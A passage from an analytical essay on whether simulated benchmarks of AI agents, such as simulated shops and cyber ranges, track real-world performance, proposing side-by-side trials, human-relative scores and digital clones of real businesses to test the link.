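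So the gap may be growing quickly for reliable work and slowly for work that succeeds half the time. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact factors, because each curve is based on only two success rates, and the 80 per cent lengths lie far outside the range of tasks used to estimate them. The tasks also changed, and researchers probably hand over harder work as agents improve, which lowers the success rate. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models, so even a modest change in the mix of tasks could hide real progress. Naam's argument also relies heavily on forecasts and extrapolations, and part of the gap he describes may come from errors in them.

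### Does an old simulator lose its relevance?

The argument against keeping one simulator for many years is that the real job changes. An online business in 2026 depends on advertising and card payments, neither of which matters much to a vending machine. Computer security changes faster. Haigh advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and told defenders to patch flaws within hours. A fixed cyber range keeps its old flaws and has no defenders who learn. If real defenders use better AI each year, a model's score on the range could rise while its chance of success against a real company falls.

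The reply is that a simulator can rank models correctly without resembling the world. Reading an eye chart is nothing like driving, yet the chart can show which of two drivers sees better, and nobody updates it when cars change. By the same argument, an agent that keeps accurate records for a simulated year probably has an ability that many jobs need, even if the simulated shop is out of date.

This reply is sound, but it defends only the order of the models. A simulator that ranks models correctly may still exaggerate the progress between them, just as an eye chart that ranks eyesight correctly doesn't show how many accidents better eyesight will prevent. The ranking also becomes less useful once other abilities limit performance. If all the drivers see well, an eye chart doesn't show which ones are careless. Similarly, the two models that tied on Epoch AI's index may be equally able to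 solve stated problems but differ in how well they decide what the job requires.

### Measuring the same models in both places

To establish whether a trend in the simulator holds in real work, a tester needs results for the same models in both settings over several generations. Two rankings of four models would match by chance only once in 24 times, but a match would still be weak evidence, because two series that both rise over time will agree on the order whether or not one predicts the other. The evidence would be stronger if the models that jumped ahead of the trend in the simulator also did so in real work, by a similar proportion.

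The real trials would have to run side by side, because markets change between releases. A tester could give this year's model and its three predecessors similar businesses in the same weeks, then repeat the trial with each new release. MMM-Bench ran its three models at the same time, but all three were new. If results varied as much as they did there, a $50 difference between two models would reach two standard errors with about 47 businesses per model. At the average loss of $183 per business, that would cost about $8,600 per model, plus computing.

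The simulated and real results also need a common unit. One option is to express each model's result as a percentage of what a competent person achieves in the same conditions, which would require paying people to run both the simulated and the real business. If a series of models went from 10 to 25 to 40 per cent of the human result in the simulator, and from 5 to 20 to 35 per cent in real shops, the gap would stay at 5 points. If the real figures were 5, 8 and 11 per cent, most of the simulated progress would not have carried over.

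Andon Labs could make such checks cheaper by cloning its real shops into simulations, which ZenML calls "digital clones", as it did with its radio station. A tester could let a model run the clone for a month while the same model continued to run the real shop, and compare the two sets of accounts. Repeating this with each generation of models would show whether the simulated results were drifting further from the real ones. The trials should include older models while their developers still offer them.
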